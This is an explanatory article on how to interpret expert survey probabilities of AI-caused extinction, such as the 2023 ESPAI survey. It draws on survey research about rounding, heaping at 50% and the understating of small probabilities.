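# Round numbers, fifty-fifty answers and small probabilities in expert surveys on AI catastrophe

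## What do AI catastrophe surveys ask, and what numbers come back?

Over the past decade, several research groups have asked specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) for the percentage chance that the technology will lead to human extinction or something about as bad. There are no past cases to check the answers against, so the surveys measure what people believe and how they turn that belief into a number. Journalists, politicians and other researchers mostly see summaries, such as that AI researchers give a 5% chance of catastrophe, or that more than a third of them give at least 10%. The individual answers cluster at a few values, chiefly 0%, 5%, 10% and 50%, and it is not obvious what a person who gives one of those numbers believes.

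A percent-chance question asks survey respondents for the probability of an event as a number from 0 to 100. Suppose ten people give the answers 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 12, 50 and 50. Three chose 5 and nobody chose 4 or 6, so 5 is a heap, a value that far more respondents give than the values beside it. The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, or the point halfway between the middle two if the number of answers is even. Here the median is 5. The mean, or ordinary average, is 14. The tail share is the share of respondents whose answer is at or above a threshold. Four of the ten answered 10% or more, so the tail share at a 10% threshold is 40%.

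A few odd answers affect these summaries very differently. Without the two answers of 50, the mean drops from 14 to 5 and the tail share from 40% to 25%, while the median stays at 5. But rounding can shift the median, because it falls on a value that several people chose. If the three people who wrote 5 all believed 3, the true median would be 3, and the mean would hardly change.

### How the 2023 survey worked

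Most of the commonly cited figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the October 2023 round. The team listed everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five major AI conferences or in one journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 of the addresses failed. In total, 2,778 people answered at least one question, or 15% of those with a working address. The team offered each of them $50, after a pilot in which paid invitations drew clearly more responses than unpaid ones.

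The 15% response rate raises the concern that alarmed researchers were more likely to take part. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, that the invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not risk. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that committed worriers do not drive the median, though Grace acknowledges that this kind of bias is hard to eliminate. For comparison, a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, with similar recruitment, had a 4% response rate.

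For several topics, AI Impacts wrote more than one version of a question, and the survey software randomly assigned each respondent one version. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the wording rather than from differences between the people. The survey asked nearly every respondent about extinction twice, first in a question that everyone received and again near the end in one of three variants. According to AI Impacts, 97% of respondents answered the first question and 95% answered the second.

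### Four questions and their answers

AI Impacts asked every respondent to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. The term meant machines that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then judged its long-run effect on humanity by dividing 100% among five outcomes: extremely good, good on balance, more or less neutral, bad on balance, and extremely bad. AI Impacts gave human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome.

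The three variants each asked for a single probability:

- **General version** (about half of respondents): the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction, or a disempowerment of the human species that is similarly permanent and severe.
- **Loss-of-control version** (about a quarter): the probability that humans' inability to control future advanced AI systems will cause the same outcome.
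- **Hundred-year version** (about a quarter): the general version with a time limit, the next 100 years.

These three questions were open-ended, with a blank to fill in and no marked scale or list of options. When cleaning the data, Grace and colleagues stripped percent signs from numerical answers and discarded two replies to the extinction questions because the numbers were below 0 or above 100. Respondents could make such mistakes only if they typed their own numbers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also shows the blanks for neighbouring questions, each followed by "% chance". On the five-outcome question, by contrast, the form did not accept invalid entries.

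The table combines figures from the journal article with those that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gave in the preprint of the same title.

| 2023 question | Answers | Median | Mean | Tail share (at least 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five outcomes: share given to "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control version | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
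| Hundred-year version | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

On the five-outcome question, 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, about a fifth gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave 10% or more. One in ten of all respondents gave 25% or more. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, while the median stayed at 5%.

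Round numbers appear even in the summary statistics. The medians for the five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, all multiples of five. For the single-probability questions, Grace and colleagues also report the interquartile range, which is the distance between the answers one quarter and three quarters of the way up the ordered list. It is 19 points for the general version, 29 for loss of control and 19.9 for the hundred-year version. The simplest reading is that those two answers were 1% and 20% for the general version, 1% and 30% for loss of control, and 0.1% and 20% for the hundred-year version. If so, about a quarter of the hundred-year group gave 0.1% or less, so at least some AI researchers are willing to answer with a decimal.

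The means are harder to reconcile. Largely the same people averaged 9% on the five-outcome question and between 14% and 19% when asked for a single probability. The five-outcome question assumes that high-level machine intelligence arrives, which should raise the answers, if anything. One possible explanation is the format. Someone who answers 50% to a single-probability question doesn't have to assign any other probabilities, but someone who gives 50% to "extremely bad" has to divide the rest among four milder outcomes. That may discourage careless answers of 50%. Another possible explanation is the wording. Permanent disempowerment without extinction clearly fits the single-probability questions, but on the five-outcome question a respondent might have counted it as "on balance bad". The averages alone don't show which explanation is right.

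The group asked about extinction through loss of control gave higher probabilities than the group asked about extinction from AI advances in general, with a median of 10% against 5% and a mean of 19.4% against 16.2%. Yet the narrower event cannot be more probable, because it is one of the ways the general one could happen. The gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error (the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce), so luck in the random assignment is unlikely to explain it. The 2022 survey had the same ordering, in much smaller groups. Perhaps the mention of control raised the answers by bringing a concrete story to mind.

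None of the four questions is about literal extinction alone. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear how much probability respondents put on the death of every human and how much on other severe outcomes, and some respondents commented on risks other than extinction. Quoting the 5% median as researchers' "chance of human extinction" is therefore a simplification, even apart from any rounding.

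### Surveys since 2023

Grace ran ESPAI again in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. The 2023 round still appears to be the latest with published results, and researchers still use it as a benchmark. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared the answers of 241 language models with those of the 1,321 researchers who received the general version in 2023.

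Newer surveys differ in who answers them, what counts as a catastrophe and what form the answers take. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked the attendees, many of them leaders in AI safety, for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question closely resembles the ESPAI versions, but most of the summit respondents had already chosen to work on the problem, so the gap between their median of 25% and ESPAI's median of 5% mainly reflects who was asked.

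*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. (In a Delphi study, a panel answers in several rounds and sees the group's results between them.) It counted any outcome with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. For 18 of the 24 AI risks, the panel put the chance of such an outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10%. That 10% and ESPAI's 10% refer to different events over different periods.

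*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. This figure is the share of researchers who back a policy rather than a probability estimate.

Some survey questions offer categories instead of asking for a number. ESPAI, for example, asked whether AI that does nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. Respondents chose among five bands, and 24% picked "about even chance (41-60%)". That band covers people who believe 45%, people who believe exactly 50% and people who have no idea, and later analysis can't distinguish them. A 2022 survey of computational linguists didn't ask for probabilities at all. According to Grace and colleagues,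 36% of its respondents agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Respondents could agree with that whether they thought the probability was 2% or 60%.

### Why the exact numbers matter

In September 2026, an estimate of the chance of human extinction became the subject of a public dispute. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The article added that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, but that almost nobody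 outside would board a plane on those odds. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called such figures "a hunch with a percent sign".

Other researchers' estimates appeared in the same weeks, but their differing conditions make them hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records roughly 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no time limit in the statement cited. It also records a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger's 10% and Irving's 50% are both values at which survey answers cluster. Shendruk correctly objects that no data support such numbers, but a survey can still accurately report what people believe if the numbers match their beliefs. There are three separate reasons to suspect that they don't.

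Respondents may round their answers, so a reported 5% may stand for a range of beliefs, called a rounding interval. The interval is 2.5% to 7.5% for someone who rounds to the nearest five, but only 4.5% to 5.5% for someone who rounds to the nearest whole percentage, and the answer alone doesn't show which applies. Rounding can move an answer up or down, so some of the errors may cancel in a mean, but they need not cancel in a median that falls on a round number many respondents gave.

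Some answers of 50% may not be estimates. A respondent who does not know what probability to give may write 50% to mean "it could go either way", while another may believe that the chance is even. An analyst cannot distinguish the two from the answer alone, but can check whether there are more answers of 50% than the rest of the distribution would suggest. On a question where most people answer 10% or less, each 50% from someone who should have left the question blank raises the mean.

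The percent format may also inflate small probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 100, the smallest whole number above zero is 1, so a respondent who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 has to think of typing 0.01. Many people may not consider that and may pick a small number such as 1 or 5 instead. An odds format, which asks for "1 in X", makes very small chances much easier to write down. If AI researchers share this habit, some who report 5% could believe the probability is hundreds of times smaller.

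## Why do answers pile up on round numbers?

Percent-chance answers cluster on round numbers whatever the subject, so the clusters in ESPAI need no explanation specific to AI. The best evidence comes from economists, who since the early 1990s have asked large samples of ordinary households for the percent chance that they will lose their jobs, that they will live to 75 or that the stock market will rise. Some of these surveys ask the same person dozens of these questions, so an analyst can interpret a single answer of 5% by looking at how that person uses the scale in general.

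### Round answers in the Health and Retirement Study

The richest of these surveys is the US Health and Retirement Study, which interviews Americans aged 50 and over every two years. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, tabulated its answers from 2002 to 2014. The table shows the 2006 answers to five of the questions, each as a percentage of everyone asked that question.

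| Percent chance of ... | 0 or 100 | 50 | Other multiples of 10 | Other multiples of 5 | Any other number | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| living to 75 or more | 20.5 | 22.2 | 37.5 | 14.4 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| a US economic depression within ten years | 12.6 | 23.8 | 40.4 | 14.2 | 1.2 | 7.8 |
| a rise in mutual funds within a year | 7.7 | 23.1 | 33.9 | 10.6 | 0.7 | 24.0 |
| losing one's job within a year | 47.9 | 10.7 | 27.4 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
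| moving to a nursing home within five years | 47.0 | 10.1 | 23.1 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 7.5 |

The 80 whole numbers from 0 to 100 that are not multiples of five together drew at most 3% of the answers. Among the 53 questions Giustinelli and colleagues examined, the one with the most unrounded answers was about medical bills of $8,000 or more in the coming year, and only 7% of its answers were not multiples of five.

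In the two middle columns, the eight multiples of ten (10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 70, 80 and 90) drew two to three times as many answers as the ten values ending in five (5, 15, 25 and so on). If everyone rounded to the nearest five, the two groups would be about the same size, so many people must round to the nearest ten. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari drew the same inference from the 2006 answers and concluded that people differ in how much they round.

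Grouping the answers by person shows the differences clearly. In 2006 each respondent got about 22 questions asking for a percent chance. Only 16% of respondents ever gave a number that was not a multiple of five. For 51%, the most precise answer was a multiple of five such as 15 or 35, and for 26% it was a multiple of ten. Another 4% used only 0, 50 and 100.

The interviewers may have contributed to this. Before the first question, they explained the scale with a weather example that gave unlikely rain a 10 percent chance and likely rain an 80 percent chance. Ying (2017) quotes these instructions in a thesis that repeats the 2010 analysis under the same title and extends it to Europe. Europeans rounded even more coarsely than Americans. Ying first matched the two surveys for the number of questions, since a person who answers more questions has more chances to give an unusual number. After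 this matching, about two thirds of European men in 2006 had a multiple of ten as their most precise answer, compared with 41% of American men. Authors at AI conferences come from many countries, so rounding habits measured on Americans may not apply to them exactly.

### From an answer to a rounding interval

A single answer does not show how much the respondent rounded, so Manski and Molinari proposed inferring it from the person's other answers.

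An analyst first finds the most precise of a person's answers to a class of questions, such as those about health. The analyst then replaces each answer in that class with a rounding interval whose width depends on the most precise one, using the rules below.

| Most precise answer the person gives | Interval for each of the person's answers |
|---|---|
| only 0 and 100 | 50 points either side |
| only 0, 50 and 100 | 25 points either side |
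| a multiple of 10 | 5 points either side |
| a multiple of 5 | 2.5 points either side |
| a number from 1 to 4 or 96 to 99 | exact for answers up to 5 or from 95; otherwise 2.5 points either side |
| any other number, such as 37 | exact |

No interval extends below 0 or above 100, and a question left unanswered gets the whole range from 0 to 100.

In an example from Giustinelli and colleagues, a respondent answers four questions about personal finances with 5, 30, 60 and 85. The most precise of these answers are 5 and 85, so under the 2010 rules the person rounds to the nearest five. The 5 becomes a range of 2.5 to 7.5, and the 85 a range of 82.5 to 87.5. Suppose a second person answers the same questions with 5, 37, 62 and 91. Someone who writes 37 evidently works in whole percentages and could just as easily have written 4 or 6 instead of 5, so Manski and Molinari would take this person's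 5 as exact. Strictly, a person who rounds to the nearest whole number could believe anything from 4.5 to 5.5. *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys* (Gouret, 2016) explains that some later economic models allow for that half point. Either way, the first person's 5 covers a range at least five times as wide as the second person's.

The last step is to compute with the intervals. Suppose a third person joins the two above, rounds to the nearest ten and answers 10, which stands for 5 to 15. At face value the three answers average 6.7. The lower ends average (4.5 + 2.5 + 5) / 3 = 4 and the upper ends average (5.5 + 7.5 + 15) / 3 = 9.3, so the true average lies between 4 and 9.3. The same reasoning works for a tail share. At face value one person in three gives at least 10%, but that person may believe 6%, so the true share is either a third or zero. These bounds are wide because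 Manski and Molinari assume nothing about where in the interval a belief lies. If upward and downward rounding mostly cancelled, the true average would be close to 6.7, but we can't tell from the answers alone whether they do.

The width of the intervals depends a good deal on which questions the analyst pools. Ying found that when only the health questions were pooled, 37% of respondents got a ten-point interval for the question about living to 75, and 39% got a five-point interval. When questions on all subjects were pooled, the figures were 17% and 59%. The extra questions gave people more chances to give a precise number, and under the 2010 rules a single precise number narrows every interval that person gets.

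Ying also found an apparent mistake in how the original calculation handled 5, the answer that matters most here. Under the stated rules, if a person answers 2 to one question and 5 to another, the 5 should be treated as exact. Manski and Molinari apparently treated it as a range from 2.5 to 7.5.

An interval that is too narrow can leave out the person's belief. This is a worse error than making the interval too wide, which only makes the bounds less informative. Giustinelli and colleagues therefore later asked for more evidence before they counted anyone as a fine rounder: at least two answers of the required precision, one of which may be about a different subject.

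Gouret argues that many of the intervals are still too narrow. The evidence comes from another American survey, which first asked people for the lowest and highest amounts that a $1,000 investment might be worth in a year, and then for the percent chance that it would be worth more than certain sums. Someone who has just put the lowest possible value at $950 should be nearly certain that the investment will be worth more than $900, but many people were not. A person who instead answers 60% is very unlikely to hold a belief between 55% and 65%. After allowing for people who use "lowest possible" loosely, Gouret concluded that a majority of the 50s, and many of the other multiples of ten, were rounded far more coarsely than Manski and Molinari assumed. Some of these contradictions may come from misreading the question rather than from rounding, but the interval would still not contain what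 the person believes.

### Finer answers near 0 and 100

The 2010 rules mostly treat a person as rounding to the same degree across the whole scale. Giustinelli and colleagues could check this because they had an average of 107 answers per person from seven waves (rounds) of a repeated survey. They first plotted each person's answers for a random sample of 100 respondents. Many gave multiples of 5 or single percentages near 0 and 100 but only multiples of 10 in between.

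The pattern held in the full sample of about 28,000 people. Giustinelli and colleagues counted answers below 25 or above 75 as the ends of the scale. On questions about health, 45% of respondents rounded less at the ends than in the middle, compared with 61% on personal finances and 40% on the general economy. Between 3% and 7% rounded more at the ends. The journal version, *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations* (2022), summarizes these shares as about half and about 5%. Giustinelli and colleagues also noticed that 25 and 75 are more popular than other numbers ending in 5, perhaps because people think of them as one chance in four and three in four.

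The respondent who answered 5, 30, 60 and 85 used odd multiples of five near the ends and multiples of ten in the middle. Giustinelli and colleagues therefore treat the 5 as a range of 2.5 to 7.5, the same as under the older rules, but widen the range for the 30 from 27.5–32.5 to 25–35.

This is fairly good news for surveys of AI risk, where most answers lie near the bottom of the scale. An answer of 5% is usually more precise than an answer of 40% in percentage points, but it is still vague in proportion. If a researcher rounds to the nearest 5, an answer of 5% can stand for anything from 2.5% to 7.5%, and the top of that range is three times the bottom. When an answer of 60% stands for 55% to 65%, the top is less than a fifth higher than the bottom. So a reader can't tell from the 5% whether the researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at one in forty or one in thirteen.

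People who round to tens near the ends of the scale cannot answer 5, so they must choose between 0 and 10. Of the three subjects, the general economy is the closest to the future of humanity, and on questions about it 49% of respondents rounded this way. Another 25% rounded to fives near the ends and 9% to whole percentages. The rest rounded more coarsely or gave too few answers to classify. If everyone in this population believed an event had a 4% chance, about half would answer 0, a quarter would answer 5, and fewer than one in ten would answer 4. If they all believed 6%, the first group would answer 10 instead. One shared belief can therefore produce separate clusters at 0 and 5, or at 5 and 10, without any real disagreement. AI researchers probably round less than this, since Giustinelli and colleagues found that people with more education and higher cognitive scores gave finer answers.

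Rounding cannot explain every round answer. Someone who believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 and rounds to the nearest 5% or 10% will answer 0, so if that person answers 5%, the reason must be something other than ordinary rounding.

The approach depends on rounding being a lasting habit, because otherwise a person's other answers would reveal little about the one being interpreted. Giustinelli and colleagues sorted people by their most precise answer to twelve questions that appeared in every wave. From one wave to the next, 41% to 44% stayed in the same category, and about 80% stayed in the same or a neighbouring one. Even between 2002 and 2014, the second figure was 78%. The three economists call this stability remarkable, which seems a little strong. Most people fall into two neighbouring categories, multiples of ten and multiples of five, so many would match by chance. If people's categories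 in 2006 and 2008 had been unrelated, about 30% would have matched exactly and about 70% would have been in the same or a neighbouring category, compared with the actual 41% and 79%. However, one unusual answer is enough to move a person to another category, so the measure understates how steady the habit is. The habit is real, but an interval inferred from a few answers could easily be wrong for any one person. In the journal version, the three economists also test the method on answers from 2016 and report that the test validates it.

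### Why people round

Manski and Molinari suggested two motives for rounding. Some people may have a definite probability in mind, such as 6%, and say 5% because it is simpler. Their exact belief then lies somewhere in the rounding interval, which is 2.5% to 7.5% if they round to the nearest 5%. Others may have only a vague idea of the probability and choose a round number to convey that. They have no exact number to recover, and the range they find plausible may be much wider than the rounding interval. Gouret adds that working out a probability takes effort, and that someone with limited time may stop at the first plausible number. That number may be a poor guide even to their own opinion.

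Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, put the matter to respondents directly. In July 2024 the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, asked a sample of households to divide 100% among several ranges of inflation for the next twelve months. Of the 2,972 households that Dovern and Glas studied, 92% used only multiples of five and 71% used only multiples of ten. The survey then pointed out the round numbers to those who had used any and asked for the main reason. The 2,174 households that replied chose as follows:

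| Main reason for rounding | Share |
|---|---|
| The rounded values are my actual expectations | 41% |
| I wanted to simplify my answer | 24% |
| I was uncertain about my answer | 14% |
| I wanted to save time | 7% |
| I am not familiar with probability, or with inflation | 6% |
| I would have preferred not to answer | 4% |
| Another reason | 4% |

Taken at face value, these replies suggest that vague belief is a minor cause of rounding and that low effort is an even smaller one. But "my actual expectations" is an ambiguous reply, because someone who has only ever thought about inflation in steps of ten points could choose it sincerely even though their belief is imprecise. Dovern and Glas also warn that people may not know why they rounded, or may defend their first answer after the fact. The 7% figure may be too low, since few people like to admit that they were in a hurry. The format matters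 too, because numbers that must add up to 100 are easier to manage in fives and tens. ESPAI's five-outcome question has the same requirement, which may make its answers rounder than those to its single-probability questions.

Dovern and Glas also compared households' stated reasons for rounding with their uncertainty, measured by how widely each household spread its probabilities over the possible inflation rates. Households that rounded more tended to be more uncertain, but those that named uncertainty as their reason were no more uncertain than the other rounders. Either people are poor judges of their own motives or the motives overlap so much that asking for a single reason can't separate them. Dovern and Glas also cite a laboratory experiment by Ruud, Schunk and Winter (2014), in which greater uncertainty caused more rounding. The experiment is better evidence of cause than a correlation,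 although its task had nothing to do with forecasts. Among professional forecasters, by contrast, those who express less uncertainty round more.

Some independent evidence about effort comes from research on numerical questions in general, rather than probabilities. *Video in Survey Interviews* treats round numbers as a sign of less thoughtful answering and compares three ways of running the same survey. More people rounded at least once when they spoke to a live interviewer by video than when they filled in a web form. They also rounded more than people who answered recorded video questions. A live conversation may press people to reply quickly. The households in the Health and Retirement Study also answer to an interviewer, but ESPAI's respondents typed their numbers in their own time, so haste probably affected them less.

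### What people answer when they may give a range

Besides asking people why they rounded, researchers can let them give a range and see who does. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari did this in 2016 with extra questions in the Health and Retirement Study, reported in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (2022). They asked people without dementia for the percent chance that they would develop it. An interviewer then asked whether the number was exact or whether the respondent had been "rounding or approximating". If respondents said they had rounded, the interviewer asked them to answer again without rounding, and they could give a range such as "between 30 and 40 percent".

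Of 1,255 respondents, 35% said their first number was exact. Another 14% had rounded but could give a single number when asked again. About 47% had no single number to give. Most of these gave a range when asked again, while a few had already offered one unprompted or had said "don't know" because they were unsure of the chances. The remaining 4% did not fit any group. Dovern and Glas compare their 41% with "actual expectations" to 49% in this study, but that 49% includes the 14% who admitted to rounding, so the comparable figure is 35%.

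Nearly half of these respondents had an imprecise belief about dementia, while only 14% of the German households gave uncertainty as their reason for rounding. The surveys covered different topics, and it is hard to predict whether you will develop dementia, but the way the questions were asked probably explains much of the gap. The German survey asked people to choose one motive from a list. The American survey let them show their uncertainty, and most people who had rounded did so. Offering a range may itself have made some people doubt a number they would otherwise have stood by. Giustinelli and her co-authors acknowledge that follow-up questions can make people reconsider, and say they chose neutral wording to avoid steering anyone towards a range.

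Half of the ranges were at least 20 points wide, and a tenth were 80 points or more, whereas the intervals that Manski and Molinari infer from answer patterns are usually five or ten points wide. The first answer was also often not in the middle of the range, contrary to the assumption behind the inferred intervals. Among people who gave a number and then a range, the number was the exact midpoint for 11%. It was outside the range for 31%, and for about half of those it was more than ten points outside. Rounding intervals therefore work best for people who simplify a definite belief, and they considerably understate the uncertainty of people whose belief is vague.

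Answers of 0 were the exception. Of the 206 people who first put their chance of dementia at 0, 73% called the answer exact and only 16% gave a range instead. Most of them apparently meant literally "no chance", which is debatable as a forecast.

First answers also tended to be too high when the considered answer was very low. Eight people who had rounded gave first answers averaging 16%, then settled on 0 at the second attempt. This is a very small sample, and some of the gap would arise by chance, since people whose second answer is at the very bottom of the scale can only have moved down. Still, it is a reason to suspect that quick answers about unlikely events overstate what people would say after a minute's thought.

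The study also gives the best evidence that missing knowledge causes much of the vagueness. Interviewers asked some respondents for the chance that they would buy insurance for long-term care, and 42% had only an imprecise answer. When respondents were told to assume they would never develop dementia, the share fell to 25%, and when told to assume they certainly would, it fell to 17%. A matching question about entering a nursing home produced a similar drop, from 46% to 27% and 25%. Respondents may have learned by then that calling a number exact ended the follow-up questions, which would exaggerate the effect. But the drop is what one would expect if people give ranges because they lack a relevant fact, and respondents to a question about AI and human extinction lack many relevant facts.

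In this study, people with more education were less likely to have rounded a definite number and more likely to have an imprecise probability in mind. ESPAI's single-probability questions had no such follow-up. If its respondents resemble the more educated people in this sample, many who answered 5% would have given a range if asked, and that range could easily run from near 0 to 20%.

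## When does "50%" mean "I don't know"?

In the dementia study, people who had no definite probability in mind could say so by giving the interviewer a range. When a survey accepts only a single number, some people in the same position write 50. In everyday English, "it's fifty-fifty" can mean that nobody knows how something will turn out, and someone who writes 50 in that sense has not estimated a probability.

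The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many survey answers of 50% express epistemic uncertainty, which means not knowing what probability to give. The economists Enke and Graeber give a well-known example in *Cognitive uncertainty*. In April 2011, intelligence officers told Barack Obama there was a probability of somewhere between 30% and 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular compound in Pakistan. Obama replied, "This is 50:50." Enke and Graeber take the remark to mean, in effect, "I don't know".

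### Fifties that depend on the format

In several surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, more respondents answered 50 than seemed fitting for such events. In two studies reported in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) traced this excess of 50s to the open-ended response format. It disappeared when respondents had a scale with the possible answers marked on it.

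Someone who believes the chance is even can mark 50 on a scale as easily as write it in a blank, so the extra 50s can't have been firm beliefs. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin conclude that the blank leads some people to write 50 to mean they have no idea. The result is slightly weaker evidence about what those people meant, because a marked scale may also influence answers in other ways. A row of low numbers, for instance, might suggest to an undecided person that the event is unlikely.

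In *Measuring subjective probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) report that seemingly excessive use of 50% is typical in surveys with open-ended questions. ESPAI's three single-probability questions had this format, so there is good reason to suspect that some of the 50% answers to them mean "I don't know".

Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, studied what makes the bump larger or smaller, using a large sample of adolescents and adults. One factor was whether the question was about a person or a population, and population questions produced fewer 50s. For example, a survey can ask for the percentage of people your age who will have a car accident instead of the chance that you will have one. Surveys of AI risk can't easily use the population wording, because there is only one humanity to ask about.

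Children, less educated adults and people with weaker number skills were more likely to say 50. AI researchers are highly educated and work with probabilities, so they should give fewer extra 50s than the public. But people also said 50 more often about events that felt beyond their control, so extra 50s may be one more reason why the group that got ESPAI's loss-of-control version gave higher answers than the group that got the general version. Anyone with the individual answers could test this by comparing the share of 50s in the two groups.

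### Asking people what their 50 meant

In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people for the probability of living or dying in the next ten years, and whether their number was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. Respondents were more likely to say they did not know when they had answered 50 than when they had given any other number. Less educated and less numerate people answered 50 more often, which the researchers attributed to these people more often not knowing the chances.

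Bruine de Bruin and Carman checked whether people who say they don't know are just being modest, with estimates as good as anyone else's. They could do this because a sensible estimate of one's own chance of dying should rise with age and illness. The numbers that came with a "don't know" had weaker correlations with age, diseases and visits to specialists than the numbers that respondents called good estimates. The "don't know" numbers were therefore worse, so the respondents' doubts were informative. Nobody can run the same check on answers about extinction, because there is no known fact about a respondent that a sensible estimate should vary with, as there is here with age.

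*What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret, 2015) describes a similar question that the Health and Retirement Study added in 2008. The survey asked anyone who gave a 50% chance that mutual fund shares would rise whether they meant that a rise and a fall were about equally likely, or that they were "unsure about the chances". Economists who analysed the data left out the people who were unsure. The follow-up question is easy to add and to understand, but it misses people who knew just as little and happened to answer 40.

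### Estimating the excess and redistributing it

If a survey has no follow-up question, an analyst has to estimate how many 50s are excess, meaning beyond the number the other answers would lead one to expect. *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) offers two procedures for surveys that used the open-ended format. Each infers how many people would have answered 50 on a numeric scale, then treats the remaining 50s as excess and redistributes them.

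In an invented example, 100 people answer an open-ended question and 20 of them write 50. Experience with marked scales suggests that only 10 would have chosen 50 on such a scale, so the other 10 are excess. Among the 80 people who gave a different number, 60% said 5, 30% said 10 and 10% said 30. For the second step, the analyst uses a simple rule and divides the 10 excess answers among those three numbers in the same proportions.

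| Answer | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48 | 54 |
| 10% | 24 | 27 |
| 30% | 8 | 9 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 |

In this example the median falls from 10% to 5% and the mean from 17.2% to 13.1%. The rule assumes that people with no idea would answer like everyone else if pressed. But they may have no belief at all, in which case it would be more honest to count them as missing answers and report how many there were.

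Bruine de Bruin and colleagues validated the procedures on some of their own earlier data, then applied them to probabilities given by experts in groundwater pollution and bioremediation (the use of living organisms to clean up contamination). So they considered the problem relevant to specialists as well as to the public. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to adjust a survey of AI researchers, but the adjustment would require an estimate of how many researchers would choose 50 on a marked scale. An estimate from a survey of the public about health risks would be a poor substitute.

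A cruder approach compares 50 with the other round numbers. In the 2006 Health and Retirement Study, 50 made up 23.1% of answers to the question about mutual funds. The eight multiples of ten other than 0, 50 and 100 made up 33.9%, or about 4% each, so by this measure about 19 of the 23 percentage points are excess. For the question about moving to a nursing home, 50 made up 10.1% of answers and the other multiples of ten about 3% each, an excess of about 7 points.

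These figures are too high as estimates of how many people don't know, because some people round so coarsely that 50 is the only number they use between 0 and 100. Their 50 is vague, but it still means they consider the event neither very unlikely nor very likely.

### Fifties that are rounded or real

Kleinjans and van Soest (2010), in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, built a statistical model to separate coarse rounding from "don't know". In the model, a respondent may decline to answer, say 50 to express complete uncertainty, or round a real probability to a multiple of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50.

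The model can be used to separate the two sorts of 50 because coarse rounding also produces 0s and 100s. People who round to the nearest 50 will answer 0 if they think the probability is below 25%, and 100 if they think it is above 75%. If their beliefs were spread evenly over the scale, half of them would answer 50, a quarter 0 and a quarter 100. When a question draws many 50s but few 0s and 100s, coarse rounding can't explain all the 50s.

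Kleinjans and van Soest applied the model to four questions that the Health and Retirement Study had put to the same people seven times over 12 years. Three were about receiving an inheritance, leaving a bequest of at least $10,000, and working full-time past 62, and rounding could explain almost all the answers of 50 to these. The fourth was about the chance of a health problem that limits work within the next ten years. It had more 50s than rounding could explain given its number of 0s and 100s, so some respondents were probably using 50 as a non-answer.

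A later version of the paper, *Rounding, focal point answers and nonresponse to subjective probability questions*, covers six questions. It again finds that answers of 50 that mean "I don't know" matter for some of them. The estimated distribution of people's real beliefs did not change much when rounding, these 50s and missing replies were all taken into account.

Gouret's paper on the fifties suggests the opposite. It uses answers to the $1,000 investment question described earlier, from three survey rounds between July 1999 and March 2001. Gouret deliberately counts an answer as uninformative only when it badly contradicts the lowest and highest values the same person just gave. Even so, at least 65% of the 50s conveyed no information.

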